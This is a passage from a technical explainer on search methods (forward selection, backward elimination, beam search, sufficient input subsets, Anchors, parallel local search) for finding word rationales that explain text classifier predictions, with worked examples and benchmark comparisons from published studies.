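The difficulty also depends on whether a user needs to find a good rationale or prove that no better one exists. Suppose a search through a 120-token text finds nine words that reach the threshold. Proving that eight would not be enough could mean ruling out 8.4 × 10¹¹ sets of eight, which would take 27 years at 1,000 forward passes a second. With a fixed budget, a good result can sometimes show that little improvement is possible. If the classifier's confidence on a k-word rationale is 0.97, no other rationale can beat it by more than 0.03, because confidence can't exceed 1. If hiding the rationale lowers the confidence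 to 0.02, no other can be more comprehensive by more than 0.02. The uncertainty is greatest when a search stops at a middling value such as 0.6, which could be the best possible or far below it.

A developer can find out how often that happens by testing short texts. A 24-token sentence has 42,504 five-token rationales, and trying them all takes 43 seconds. This finds the true optimum for that sentence, which the developer can compare with the result of any faster search.

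## Greedy and beam search, one word at a time

A greedy search builds a rationale one small change at a time. At each step it tries every possible change, keeps the best one and never reverses it. This takes hundreds or thousands of forward passes, while exhaustive search could take too many to run. However, greedy search can miss words that matter only in combination.

### Forward, backward and beam search

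Forward selection starts with every token hidden. It reveals each token on its own, keeps the one that gives the highest v, and repeats with the remaining tokens until k are visible. The first step takes n forward passes, the next takes n − 1, and so on, for a total of kn − k(k − 1)/2.

Backward elimination starts with the whole text. It tries hiding each remaining token, hides the one whose absence leaves v highest, and repeats until only k tokens are visible. This takes n(n + 1)/2 − k(k + 1)/2 passes. The search takes longer with a small budget because it has more tokens to remove.

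Beam search extends forward selection by keeping the best B sets after each step instead of one. The next step tries every one-token extension of each set. B is the beam width, and a width of 1 gives ordinary forward selection. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021) uses this kind of beam search to find sets of up to k features.

| Tokens (n) | Budget (k) | Forward | Backward | Beam of width 10, at most | All subsets |
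|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 5 | 110 | 285 | 884 | 42,504 |
| 120 | 12 | 1,374 | 7,182 | 12,660 | 1.05 × 10¹⁶ |
| 774 | 39 | 29,445 | 299,145 | 287,484 | 8.5 × 10⁶⁵ |

At 1,000 passes a second, forward selection on the 774-token film review takes 29 seconds and backward elimination takes five minutes. Only the searches on the 24-token sentence fit within the 1,000 passes that Hase and colleagues typically allowed.

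All three algorithms also work for comprehensiveness if w replaces v. At each step, forward selection then hides one more token, the one whose absence lowers the confidence most.

### A pair that forward selection misses

Suppose a classifier labels the review "Not bad, decent music" positive, with these confidences:

| Visible words | v | Visible words | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | not, music | 0.51 |
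| not | 0.50 | bad, decent | 0.15 |
| bad | 0.05 | bad, music | 0.06 |
| decent | 0.62 | decent, music | 0.64 |
| music | 0.52 | not, bad, decent | 0.92 |
| not, bad | 0.85 | not, bad, music | 0.87 |
| not, decent | 0.55 | not, decent, music | 0.57 |
| all four | 0.93 | bad, decent, music | 0.17 |

With a budget of two words, forward selection picks "decent" and then "music", which gives a confidence of 0.64. The best pair is "not bad", at 0.85. Forward selection never reaches this pair because adding "not" alone to a blank text does not raise the confidence, and "bad" alone is evidence for the other class.

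Backward elimination finds the pair. It hides "music", which leaves a score of 0.92, and then "decent", which leaves 0.85. It succeeds because it tests "not" and "bad" while both are visible, when hiding either one lowers the score a lot.

A beam of width 2 keeps "decent" and "music" after the first step and fails the same way forward selection does. A beam of width 3 also keeps "not", tries adding "bad" to it, and finds the best pair. Finding the pair would be harder in a 100-word review, because "not" alone scores no better than a blank text but would have to rank among the best B of 100 single words, where B is the beam width.

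Redundant words can mislead backward elimination. In "A triumph, with superb acting and a witty script", suppose "triumph" alone gives a score of 0.90, "superb" alone 0.75 and "witty" alone 0.70. When all three are visible, hiding "triumph" may lower the score least, because the other two words provide much the same evidence. Backward elimination then discards the best one-word rationale and ends with "superb". Forward selection finds "triumph" in its first step. Running both searches and keeping the better result takes little more computation than running backward elimination alone.

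### When forward selection has a guarantee

Call v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) the gain of token i at the set S. Three properties of a value function depend on these gains:

- A function is monotone if no gain is ever negative.
- It is submodular if a token's gain never grows as more tokens become visible. Formally, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≥ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) whenever T contains S and i is outside T.
- It is supermodular if a token's gain never shrinks, which reverses the inequality.

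An additive function is both submodular and supermodular, because each token's gain is the same whichever other tokens are visible. The "or" classifier from earlier is submodular, because revealing word 1 adds 0.7 when word 2 is hidden and nothing when word 2 is visible. The "and" classifier is supermodular.

Nemhauser and others proved in 1978 that if a function is monotone and submodular, forward selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain over the empty set. For such a function, if a blank text scores 0.50 and the best k-token rationale scores 0.90, forward selection reaches at least 0.75.

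The proof compares the current set with the best set of k tokens. Adding all k of those tokens to the current set would raise its value to at least that of the best set, because the function is monotone. By submodularity, their joint gain is at most the sum of their separate gains, so at least one of them closes at least 1/k of the gap between the two values by itself. Forward selection picks a token at least as good as that one. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap remains, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%.

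The "not bad" example breaks the argument where it adds up separate gains. The two words gain 0 and −0.45 separately but 0.35 together.

Even for a classifier that meets both conditions, the guarantee generally covers only one of the two objectives. The gain of token i in w at the set S equals its gain in v at the set of all tokens outside S except i. This second set shrinks as S grows, so w is supermodular whenever v is submodular. For the "or" classifier, forward selection therefore has a guarantee for sufficiency but not for comprehensiveness, where all four words tie in the first step. If the search picks word 3, its best second choice is word 4, and the pair has a comprehensiveness of 0.3 instead of the possible 0.7. Only an additive function meets the conditions for both objectives, and in that case sorting is enough.

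### Classifiers that break the conditions

Bassan and colleagues (2026) show that value functions for single predictions are not, in general, monotone, submodular or supermodular. Submodularity and supermodularity can fail even when the hidden inputs take independent, uniformly random values. A given classifier may still meet these conditions, but we can't assume that it does.

Their three-input classifier from the previous section predicts 1 if the third input and at least one of the first two are 1. With hidden inputs set at random, fixing input 3 raises the probability of the original prediction by 0.375 when nothing else is fixed and by 0.5 once input 1 is fixed, so its gain grows. Fixing input 1 raises the probability by 0.125 when nothing else is fixed and by 0 once input 2 is fixed, so its gain shrinks. One "and" and one "or" in the same formula are therefore enough to rule out both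 properties. A review that contains both "not bad" and "great, superb" is likely to have the same mixture of growing and shrinking gains.

As the previous section explained, hiding tokens one at a time until hiding any other would take v below a threshold gives a minimal rationale if v is monotone, but not in general. (The loop that Bassan and colleagues print stops when the smallest of the possible values falls below the threshold. Their result needs the largest.)

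Suppose the text is "Fun, never dull" and the threshold is 0.80. The whole text scores 0.90, "fun never" scores 0.60, "never dull" scores 0.58 and "fun dull" scores 0.35. Removing any one word puts the score below the threshold, so the elimination method returns all three. But "fun" alone scores 0.82, so the result isn't minimal. Bassan and colleagues prove that this method always gives a minimal set for explanations averaged over a whole dataset, where the value function is monotone, but not for single predictions.

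### A claim of submodularity for images

Work on images has relied on the 63% guarantee. *Less Is More* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides an image into regions and uses forward selection to find the few that best explain a prediction. The objective adds four scores: how closely the network's internal features for the selected regions match the target, how poorly the remaining regions match it, how certain the network is, and how different the selected regions are from one another.

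Chen and colleagues state that this objective is monotone and submodular, assuming that each added region contributes to the interpretation. This assumes much of what the proof is supposed to establish. The score for difference, for example, adds up the distance from each selected region to its nearest selected neighbour. Two regions at a distance of 1 score 2 in total. Adding a duplicate of one of them reduces the total to 1, because the distance between duplicates is 0.

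Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, reject the claim, although two of them, Hua Zhang and Xiaochun Cao, were also authors of the 2024 paper. They consider the two-sided score

F(S) = v(S) − v(N∖S),

which equals comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. (They add the constant v(N), which doesn't affect the search.) They prove that F can be submodular only if it is additive. A short version of the proof has three steps:

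1. Exchanging the selected and unselected tokens reverses the sign of the score, so F(N∖S) = −F(S).
2. It follows that F({i}) − F(∅) = F(N) − F(N∖{i}). Token i has the same gain when it is the first token selected as when it is the last.
3. If F is submodular, the gain of i can only shrink as the selection grows. Since it starts and ends at the same value, it must be constant throughout. This holds for every token, so F is additive.

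The same argument shows that F can't be supermodular without being additive.

For example, suppose v is 1 if any of the three adjectives in "This movie is great, superb and beautiful" is visible and 0 otherwise. As the adjectives enter the rationale one by one, F rises from −1 to 0, stays at 0, and then rises to 1. The gains of 1, 0 and 1 neither shrink nor grow consistently.

F can be additive even when v is not. For both the "or" and the "and" classifier, F has fixed gains of 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3 for the four words. The same happens whenever tokens interact only in pairs, because each pair's effect on v(S) cancels its effect on v(N∖S). The best rationale for the two-sided score then consists of the k tokens with the largest values of

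[v({i}) − v(∅)] + [v(N) − v(N∖{i})],

which take only 2n + 2 forward passes to compute. Gu and colleagues call the required cancellation extremely restrictive, and a deep network is unlikely to satisfy it exactly. If most interactions are between pairs, however, F may be close enough to additive for greedy search to work well on it.

Greedy search does work well on images. Gu and colleagues took 5,000 images that the vision model CLIP ViT-L/14 had classified correctly and measured the average confidence as regions were restored to a blank picture in order of importance. Greedy search scored 0.824, and the best method that did not search for subsets scored 0.676. They attribute this result to greedy search selecting for early increases in confidence, which this measure rewards.

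They also point out that if a function is monotone and submodular, its gains never increase during forward selection, so a rising gain proves that at least one condition fails. When they examined two object-recognition models on the same picture, the gains mostly fell for one and rose strongly for the other.

The test adds little computation for text, because forward selection computes the gains anyway. In "Not bad, decent music", if the search continues until all the words are visible, it adds "decent" (+0.12), "music" (+0.02), "not" (−0.07) and finally "bad" (+0.36). The jump at the end shows that "bad" depends on a word already present, which gives the developer a reason to try the pair that the search missed.

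PhaseWin reduces the computation needed for greedy search. It scores all the remaining regions, accepts the best one, discards the weakest, and rechecks only a small group of promising candidates before scoring everything again. On the 5,000 images, it cut the average number of forward passes from 1,736 to 872, while the score fell from 0.824 to 0.799.

The theory behind the saving is less convincing. It assumes that regions form a few groups, and that the first region selected from a group has a large gain while later ones have small gains. But step 2 of the proof shows that a region's gain is the same whether it is selected first or last. In a group with more than one region, each region's gain would therefore have to be both large and small. So every group must contain a single region, and with n groups the bound on computation is quadratic again, as it is for ordinary greedy search. The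 measured saving doesn't depend on this theory, but the theory doesn't guarantee the same saving on text.

### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, use backward elimination in a way that avoids some of its weaknesses. Their method looks for small sets of tokens that each keep v at or above a threshold τ, and it returns several such sets for one text:

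1. Hide tokens one at a time by backward elimination until none are left, and record the order.
2. Starting from a blank text, reveal the tokens in reverse order, beginning with the last one hidden, until v reaches τ. The visible tokens form a sufficient input subset.
3. Hide that subset for good and repeat the procedure on the remaining tokens. Stop when they no longer reach τ together.

Elimination continues until every word is hidden because v can fall below the threshold and then recover. With "Fun, never dull" and a threshold of 0.80, elimination first hides "dull", which lowers v to 0.60, then "never", which raises it to 0.82, and finally "fun". The search then reveals the words in reverse order and returns {fun}, since "fun" alone meets the threshold. A search that stopped when v first fell below 0.80 would have returned the whole text.

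Each returned subset is sufficient by itself, and the method has two further guarantees, neither of which requires v to be monotone. First, removing any single token from a returned subset takes v below τ, because elimination tests every such removal and even the one that leaves v highest falls below the threshold. Removing two tokens together could still leave v at or above τ, so the subset need not be minimal. Second, the returned subsets are comprehensive as a collection, in that hiding all of them takes v below τ, unless they make up the entire text.

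Returning a collection of subsets can show that a text contains more than one complete set of evidence. For the "or" classifier with a threshold of 0.9, the method returns two subsets, such as {1, 3} and {2, 4}. For the "and" classifier, it returns all four words as one subset. The subsets never overlap, which keeps the list short but can hide alternatives. If {1, 2} and {1, 3} are both sufficient, the method may return only one of them.

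Finding the first subset in a 120-token text takes 7,260 forward passes, and each further subset takes almost as many. The passes within a step don't depend on one another, so a graphics card can run them together.

Carter and colleagues tested the method on beer reviews with a recurrent neural network that predicts a rating between 0 and 1 for the beer's aroma. They counted a prediction of at least 0.85 as positive and one of at most 0.45 as negative. They hid a word by replacing its vector with the average over the vocabulary, which changed the predictions less than replacing it with zeros or deleting the word. Most reviews had only one or two sufficient subsets.

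For comparison, they ordered the words by other methods and added them in that order until the prediction reached the same threshold.

| Ordering of the words | Median share of the text needed | Largest share |
|---|---|---|
| Backward elimination | 3.9% | 17.3% |
| Occlusion | 5.1% | 18.3% |
| LIME | 7.2% | 84.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 7.7% | 89.7% |

Backward elimination needed the fewest words, but its lead over occlusion is modest given the extra computation. In a 120-word review, the medians correspond to about five words for backward elimination and six for occlusion. The extreme cases for LIME and integrated gradients arise because the word order is fixed, so if one essential word is near the bottom, the rationale has to include everything above it. The comparison also puts integrated gradients at a disadvantage because Carter and colleagues ranked words by the absolute size of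 their scores, so words that count strongly against the prediction could come near the top.

Carter and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, which detects short local patterns, on the same reviews. Its accuracy was similar to the recurrent network's, but subsets that were sufficient for one network were typically not sufficient for the other. The convolutional network often needed only general praise such as "delicious" or "very nice", which has little to do with aroma in particular, while most of the subsets built around "complex aroma" came from the recurrent network.

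Sentences that people marked as describing the aroma were sometimes insufficient too. In one review, keeping only those sentences lowered the prediction by 0.30, from 0.928 to about 0.63.

### Greedy search against the exact optimum

None of these comparisons shows how close a greedy search comes to the best possible rationale. Vafa and colleagues measured this for a related task, explaining why a language model predicts a particular next word. Their method, greedy rationalization, uses forward selection to look for the smallest context that gives the same prediction. It starts with no context and repeatedly adds the earlier word that most raises the predicted word's probability, until the predicted word is the model's first choice.

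They built test passages from templates. One mentions landing in Japan, continues with an irrelevant sentence about a dream, and ends just before the name of the capital. The model was GPT-2, which they had also trained on incomplete contexts. For 40 examples, they searched exhaustively for the smallest sufficient context and compared its length with that of the contexts found by seven methods. All the methods except forward selection ranked the words once and added them in that order.

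| Method | Length relative to the minimum | Rationales with no irrelevant words |
|---|---|---|
| Forward selection | 1.2 | 43% |
| Attention, all layers | 2.6 | 2% |
| Attention, last layer | 2.9 | 13% |
| Gradient size | 4.1 | 6% |
| Integrated gradients | 5.2 | 0% |
| Attention, traced through the layers | 7.1 | 12% |
| Gradient times embedding | 7.4 | 1% |

The column for irrelevant words covers only the irrelevant sentence and comes from the full set of passages. Forward selection produced rationales about 20% longer than necessary, while those from the next-best method were more than twice the minimum length. This is good evidence that greedy search can do well without a guarantee, but it is limited because it comes from 40 templated passages and a different task. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of words, so a sufficient context has to single out one of them, whereas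 a sentiment classifier only has to separate two classes.

Counting forward passes understates the advantage of forward selection. These networks are transformers, whose computing time on t tokens grows roughly with t². If a search deletes the hidden tokens instead of masking them, its early passes process only a few tokens each. Vafa and colleagues calculate that finding a rationale of m tokens this way takes time proportional to m³t. For a 10-token rationale in a 1,000-token context, m³t and t² are both a million, so the search takes about as long as one pass over the full text, ignoring constant factors. Backward elimination gains much less, because most of its passes process nearly the whole text.

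### Searching for a ranking

Zhou and Shah use beam search to rank all n words in a text instead of finding a rationale of one size. They try to maximize comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, averaged over every rationale size from 0 to n. This score depends only on the order of the words, so there are n! possible rankings, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ for a 19-word sentence.

A beam search has to compare candidates before they are complete, and the form of the target makes this possible. It is an average with one term per size, and the term for size l depends only on which l words come first. Once the search has chosen the top three words, the terms for sizes 0 to 3 are fixed, whatever the order of the rest. The search therefore works as follows:

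1. Start with an empty ranking.
2. Extend each ranking in the beam with every unused word as the next most important.
3. Add up the terms known so far for each extended ranking, and keep the B rankings with the highest totals.
4. Repeat until every word has a place, then return the ranking with the highest total.

Each new term takes two forward passes, one with only the top words visible and one with only the others visible.

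On the film-review sentences mentioned earlier, Zhou and Shah compared a beam of width 100 with other methods.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
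| Gradient size | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random order | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

Beam search achieved the best score on the measure it was built to optimise, which shows that the optimisation works but does not by itself show that the explanations are better. With a beam width of 100, it took 4.37 seconds per sentence, compared with 4.75 for LIME. With a width of 1, which is plain forward selection, it took 0.38 seconds and still beat LIME, with a comprehensiveness of 0.717 and a sufficiency of 0.020. Widths above 10 brought little improvement.

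For a 19-word sentence, a beam width of 1 needs 380 forward passes and a beam width of 100 needs up to about 31,000. That is up to 82 times as many, but the wider search took only 11.5 times as long, probably because the graphics card processed many candidates at once.

A wider beam helps only a little, which suggests that forward selection already comes close to the best ranking. It doesn't prove this, because a wide beam can fill up with the same few words in different orders. Four words can appear in 24 orders, and since later terms depend only on which words have been chosen, the search could keep the best order and drop the other 23 without losing anything.

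The same observation makes an exact answer possible for sentences of this length. Zhou and Shah call exhaustive search impossible at 19 words, which is true of trying every order. But the sentence has only 2¹⁹ = 524,288 subsets, and computing v for all of them would take under nine minutes at 1,000 passes a second. If A(S) is the best total for any ordering of the words in S, then A(∅) = F(∅) and

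A(S) = F(S) + the largest A(S∖{i}) over the words i in S.

Working up from the empty set to the whole sentence gives the best ranking without any further passes. This is too slow for routine use, since a 40-word sentence would take about 35 years, but running it on a sample of short sentences would show exactly how far the beam search falls short of the best ranking.

A ranking has another drawback besides forcing rationales of different sizes to nest. Its target averages over all sizes, and about half the terms in that average concern rationales longer than half the text. Someone who wants one five-word rationale has no reason to include those terms.

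Wang and colleagues' beam search avoids both problems. It ranks candidates only against others of the same size, and one run up to size k also records the best set it found for every smaller size. These sets need not be nested, because each can grow from any candidate in the beam. For a 120-token text with k = 12 and a beam width of 10, the run for sufficiency takes at most 12,660 passes. Comprehensiveness requires a separate run on w, which has the same maximum.

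Wang and colleagues tested their search on census records and handwritten digits, not on text. Their classifiers were collections of decision trees, so they could use a probability model to average over the hidden features quickly. On census records with 11 features, two features were enough to keep the prediction the same with an average probability of 0.95. Guaranteeing the same prediction took 4.3 features on average. This shortcut doesn't work for a neural text classifier, so each average would need many forward passes.

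Ranking every token takes much more computation as texts get longer. Even with a width of 1, the method of Zhou and Shah takes n(n + 1) forward passes. That is 14,520 passes for a 120-token paragraph and about 600,000, or ten minutes, for a 774-token film review. Their software can also rank whole sentences, which reduces the count to 1,640 passes for a review of 40 sentences, but the explanation then no longer shows which individual words matter.

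## Searching over whole subsets of words

Forward selection fails on "Not bad, decent music" because it evaluates "not" before adding "bad". A search can avoid evaluating partial rationales by starting with k words and testing only other sets of k words. Most of the evidence about such searches comes from Hase and colleagues, who compared several of them with one another and with salience scores.

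### Random search and ordered search

Random search draws many random sets of k tokens and keeps the best one. It is the natural baseline because earlier draws don't influence later ones. A more sophisticated method isn't worth its forward passes unless it beats random search.

Ordered search uses 250 of its 1,000 passes to fit LIME's weights, then predicts the value of each set of k tokens by adding up its tokens' weights. It tests the 750 sets with the highest predictions, in descending order, and returns the one that the classifier itself scores best. An algorithm can produce the sets in this order without listing them all, but only because the prediction is a sum of individual weights. The paper's supplement notes that if the prediction also included effects for pairs of tokens, even finding the highest-ranked set would be intractable.

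Ordered search does at least as well as LIME's top k tokens because it tests that set first, but in a long text the improvement may be small. When choosing 12 tokens from 120, the 750 top-ranked sets mostly share the same heavily weighted tokens and differ only in a few marginal ones. If LIME has given "not" a low weight, all 750 may omit it.

### Two searches that use gradients

One backward pass gives a gradient for every token's visibility, which can suggest which tokens to try next.

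Gradient search gives each token an adjustable number and converts it into a probability that the token stays visible. At each step, it draws a random mask from these probabilities, runs the classifier and adjusts the numbers to make the original prediction more likely. A penalty keeps the expected number of visible tokens close to 5% of the text. Every 20 steps, the method measures the actual score of the k tokens with the highest numbers, and it returns the best set found this way. The 5% target may hurt performance when the budget is 20% or 50%.

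Taylor search moves from one set of k tokens to another by swapping a visible token for a hidden one. Let the loss be minus the logarithm of the classifier's confidence in its original prediction, and let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to token i's entry in the mask. Revealing token i and hiding token j should change the loss by about

gᵢ − gⱼ.

The best swap for sufficiency has the lowest value, since a lower loss means higher confidence, and the best swap for comprehensiveness has the highest. (Hase and colleagues print the reverse, presumably another slip in the notation.) The search follows several sets at once, as in beam search. Its weakness is that the estimate holds only for small changes, and hiding a whole word is a large change.

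### Anchors

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) looks for a set of words, called an anchor, that nearly guarantees the predicted label. Precision is how often the label stays the same when the anchor words are kept and the others are randomly replaced, and it must be at least 95%. Each substitute has the same part of speech as the original word, and similar words are more likely to be chosen. If the classifier labels "This movie is not bad" as positive, the anchor is "not" and "bad". Precision is the average version of sufficiency from an earlier section, applied to the label instead of the confidence.

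Among the sets that pass, Ribeiro and colleagues prefer the one with the largest coverage, the probability that a randomly altered text still contains every word in the set. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default code for text looks for the shortest anchor instead, because coverage can take a lot of computation and shorter anchors tend to have more of it.

Anchors grows its candidates one word at a time with a beam of width 10, so it does not move between complete subsets. Its distinctive feature is that it treats the allocation of forward passes as a multi-armed bandit problem. Each pass on a randomly altered text gives more evidence about a candidate's precision. The algorithm repeatedly samples the candidate with the highest estimated precision and the one that could still plausibly overtake it, so unpromising candidates get few passes. It stops when the second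 candidate is unlikely to be better than the first by more than 0.1.

Anchors is at a disadvantage on the metrics that Hase and colleagues use. Its search does not reward higher confidence once the label is safe, it can return fewer than k words, and it does not test what happens when those words are hidden. It may still help people predict what a system will do. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict how a system would answer questions about two photographs. After seeing one anchor made of words from a question, the students were right in 93.0% of their predictions for one photograph and 98.9% for the other, compared with 57.5% and 76.3% after one LIME explanation. They also made far fewer predictions with anchors than with LIME, in only about 30% of cases, because they could tell when an anchor did not apply.

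FRED, a method from *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (2023), searches for the smallest set of tokens whose removal lowers the confidence by a chosen share, a criterion closer to comprehensiveness. It generates one collection of randomly altered texts and, for each candidate set, averages the drop in confidence over the texts that lack it. Using the same forward passes for all candidates saves computation, but each average also includes the effect of any other tokens missing from those texts.

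### Parallel local search

The method that did best in the comparison uses neither weights nor gradients. For sufficiency, parallel local search works as follows:

1. Draw ten random sets of k tokens and compute v for each. Each set starts a separate run.
2. In each run, swap one randomly chosen visible token for a randomly chosen hidden one. If any run has already tested the resulting set, make another random swap from there, and continue until the set is new.
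3. Run the classifier on the new sets.
4. In each run, move to the new set if its v is higher than that of the current set. Otherwise stay with the current set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until each run has used 100 forward passes, and return the best set from all ten.

Here is how a single run might go on "Not bad, decent music" with k = 2, using the confidences from the previous section.

| Pass | Change | Visible words | v | Result |
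|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random start | bad, music | 0.06 | Starting point |
| 2 | "decent" replaces "bad" | decent, music | 0.64 | Accept |
| 3 | "not" replaces "music" | not, decent | 0.55 | Reject |
| 4 | "not" replaces "decent" | not, music | 0.51 | Reject |
| 5 | "not" replaces "decent" again, then "bad" replaces "music" | not, bad | 0.85 | Accept |

After pass 2, the run is at the pair where forward selection ended. This pair is a local optimum, so any one swap makes it worse. In pass 5, the first swap gives "not, music", which the run has already tested, so it has to make a second swap before running the classifier, and this lets it escape.

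This way of escaping matters less in longer texts. A set of 12 tokens from a text of 120 has 12 × 108 = 1,296 neighbours one swap away, so a swap seldom leads to a set that the search has already tested. The main protection against getting stuck in longer texts is starting ten runs from different sets. Simulated annealing, a related method, escapes by sometimes accepting a worse set, especially early in the search. Hase and colleagues tried it and preferred to accept only improvements.

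For comprehensiveness, the search hides the k tokens in the set, and a run moves whenever a swap lowers the confidence on the remaining text. In the example, the best pair to hide is "not" and "decent", which leaves "bad, music" at a confidence of 0.06 and gives a comprehensiveness of 0.87. This time no run can get stuck at a worse pair, because every other pair has a swap that lowers the confidence further.

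### The comparison

Hase and colleagues used 500 test texts from each of six datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten BERT classifiers normally from different random seeds, and ten more with counterfactual training, which includes partly hidden texts in the training data. They gave each method their usual budget of 1,000 passes per explanation, and all methods except integrated gradients hid tokens by blocking attention. Anchors took more than three times as long as the other searches for the same number of passes, so they ran it on only three to ten classifiers per dataset.

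The table gives the results with counterfactual training for the three most informative methods. Scores are in percentage points, averaged over budgets of 5, 10, 20 and 50%. Lengths are the average number of tokens that the methods may hide.

| Dataset | Length | Sufficiency (lower is better): local / random / LIME | Comprehensiveness (higher is better): local / random / LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 11 | 2.68 / 2.70 / 5.92 | 49.25 / 48.98 / 45.75 |
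| SNLI | 24 | 14.16 / 15.38 / 27.08 | 86.18 / 84.63 / 75.34 |
| BoolQ | 120 | −3.52 / −2.51 / −1.56 | 47.80 / 31.62 / 36.25 |
| FEVER | 279 | −3.66 / −1.24 / 0.39 | 24.07 / 18.84 / 22.06 |
| MultiRC | 315 | −9.77 / −5.97 / −5.90 | 26.96 / 22.19 / 28.57 |
| Evidence Inference | 482 | −20.33 / −12.69 / −14.92 | 38.71 / 26.48 / 33.97 |

Parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search. Its largest lead over the next-best method on sufficiency was 5.4 points, on Evidence Inference, where LIME came second. In the main results it lost only once, to LIME on comprehensiveness for MultiRC.

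The largest gain in comprehensiveness was 17 points, on BoolQ with ordinary training. In the full results for that case, some of the more elaborate methods did poorly.

| Method | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel local search | −1.17 | 72.78 |
| Random search | −0.58 | 55.78 |
| Ordered search | 0.09 | 51.59 |
| LIME | 2.15 | 52.02 |
| Gradient search | 5.12 | 30.04 |
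| Taylor search | 6.01 | 46.32 |
| Anchors | 11.98 | 29.87 |
| Integrated gradients | 20.78 | 16.80 |

Gradient search and Taylor search did worse than random search on both measures. Backward passes count towards the budget, so methods that use gradients can test fewer sets. Here the gradients were not informative enough to make up for that.

Compared with random search, LIME did much better on comprehensiveness than on sufficiency. In the main results, which cover the five datasets other than SST-2, it lost nine of ten comparisons on sufficiency, by as much as 21.5 points, but won seven of ten on comprehensiveness. This is likely because LIME gives more weight to samples that resemble the original text, so its scores describe the effect of words when most of the text is visible. Comprehensiveness at small budgets also tests the classifier with most of the text visible, whereas sufficiency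 tests it with most of the text hidden.

In the supplement's tests with RoBERTa classifiers on SNLI and FEVER, parallel local search again came first on both measures. The supplement also reports results for two datasets using the change in log-odds instead of probability. The pattern was much the same, and LIME still won on MultiRC.

### Why random search does well on short texts

An average SNLI text has 24 hideable tokens, so the 5% and 10% budgets allow two and three tokens, which gives only 276 possible pairs and 2,024 possible triples. A thousand random draws will include nearly all the pairs and a large share of the triples, leaving little for a cleverer search to find.

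At larger budgets, random search tests only a tiny fraction of the subsets, but the best of 1,000 random sets still ranks, on average, in the top 0.1% of all sets of that size. Whether that is good enough depends on how much the classifier's confidence varies among the top sets. If a review contains many words that support the prediction, thousands of sets will score almost as well as the best.

Random search fails when a good rationale needs several particular words from a long text. If the confidence depends on three words out of 120 and the budget is 12 words, a random set includes all three with a probability of about 1 in 1,280, so 1,000 draws have a 54% chance of finding such a set. With four words, that chance drops to 6%. Local search can find the words one at a time if each one raises the confidence when added, but it loses this advantage if the words raise the confidence only in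 combination.

The results fit this account. With counterfactual training, parallel local search beat random search by 1.2 points of sufficiency and 1.6 points of comprehensiveness on SNLI, but by 7.6 and 12.2 points on Evidence Inference.

### The check against exhaustive search

Hase and colleagues ran exhaustive search on the 500 shortest SST-2 test texts to see how close the other searches came to the best possible rationales. With ordinary training, the optimal comprehensiveness averaged 56.29 and the optimal sufficiency averaged −0.91. Parallel local search reached 56.28 and −0.91, random search reached 56.11 and −0.91, and LIME reached 52.42 and 1.98.

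The near-perfect score is little evidence of how the method performs on long documents, because these texts average only 11 tokens. A text of 12 tokens has at most 924 subsets of any one size. Parallel local search never repeats a subset, so 1,000 passes are enough to test all of them, and the method amounts to exhaustive search in a random order on such texts. The check mainly confirms that the program works and that LIME's scores leave room for improvement even on short texts.

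On a 482-token document, the same 1,000 passes test a negligible share of the subsets. With a 5% budget, the rationale has 25 tokens and the other 457 start outside it. A run of 100 passes makes about 99 swaps, so each of those 457 tokens has only about a 20% chance of being tried in that run. The ten runs try different tokens, but a good token found in one run does not carry over to another.

Hase and colleagues have direct evidence that parallel local search stops too early on long texts. When they plotted scores against the number of passes on FEVER, random and ordered search had levelled off by 1,000 passes, while parallel local search was still improving. We can therefore conclude from its scores on long documents that it found better rationales than its competitors, but not how much better the best rationale would be.

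### A smaller budget

The main comparison favours searching in one respect, by allowing it four times as many passes as LIME. LIME uses 996 passes to fit a single set of weights and 4 to score the resulting rationales, one for each budget level. The searches start again at each level, so they use 4,000 passes to produce their four rationales.

On Evidence Inference, which has the longest documents, parallel local search took 5 hours to explain 500 texts at one budget level, or 36 seconds per rationale. LIME took 2.5 hours. The search would take 20 hours for four budget levels, while LIME's weights already cover all four. The slides for the paper report about two seconds for one search in more favourable conditions.

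Hase and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which the searches had 250 passes per level, or 1,000 in total, the same as LIME. A search method beat LIME in 15 of 24 comparisons and LIME won 8. Most of LIME's wins were on comprehensiveness, where it had the highest average in 7 of 12 cases, including both training conditions on each of the three datasets with the longest documents. On FEVER with ordinary training, for example, LIME scored 33.86, random search 29.13 and parallel local search 25.81.

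With 250 passes, each of the ten local runs gets only 25. On a 482-token document with a 5% budget, the chance that a run tries any particular token from outside its starting set falls to about 5%. The final sets are little better than the random sets they started from, while random search benefits from testing 250 unrelated sets. Fewer, longer runs might have done better, though Hase and colleagues chose ten after trying 1, 5, 10 and 25 runs with the full budget.

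LIME makes better use of a small number of passes because each pass gives some information about all the tokens, while a local search uses each pass only to decide between two sets. For long documents, starting one of the local runs from LIME's top k tokens might work well, but every run in this comparison started from a random set.

Hase and colleagues recommend LIME when someone needs rationales of many sizes, has little computing time and cares about comprehensiveness. Otherwise they recommend parallel local search. For a single five-word rationale, the main comparison is the relevant one, because the search needs no extra passes for other sizes.

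### Genetic and tree searches

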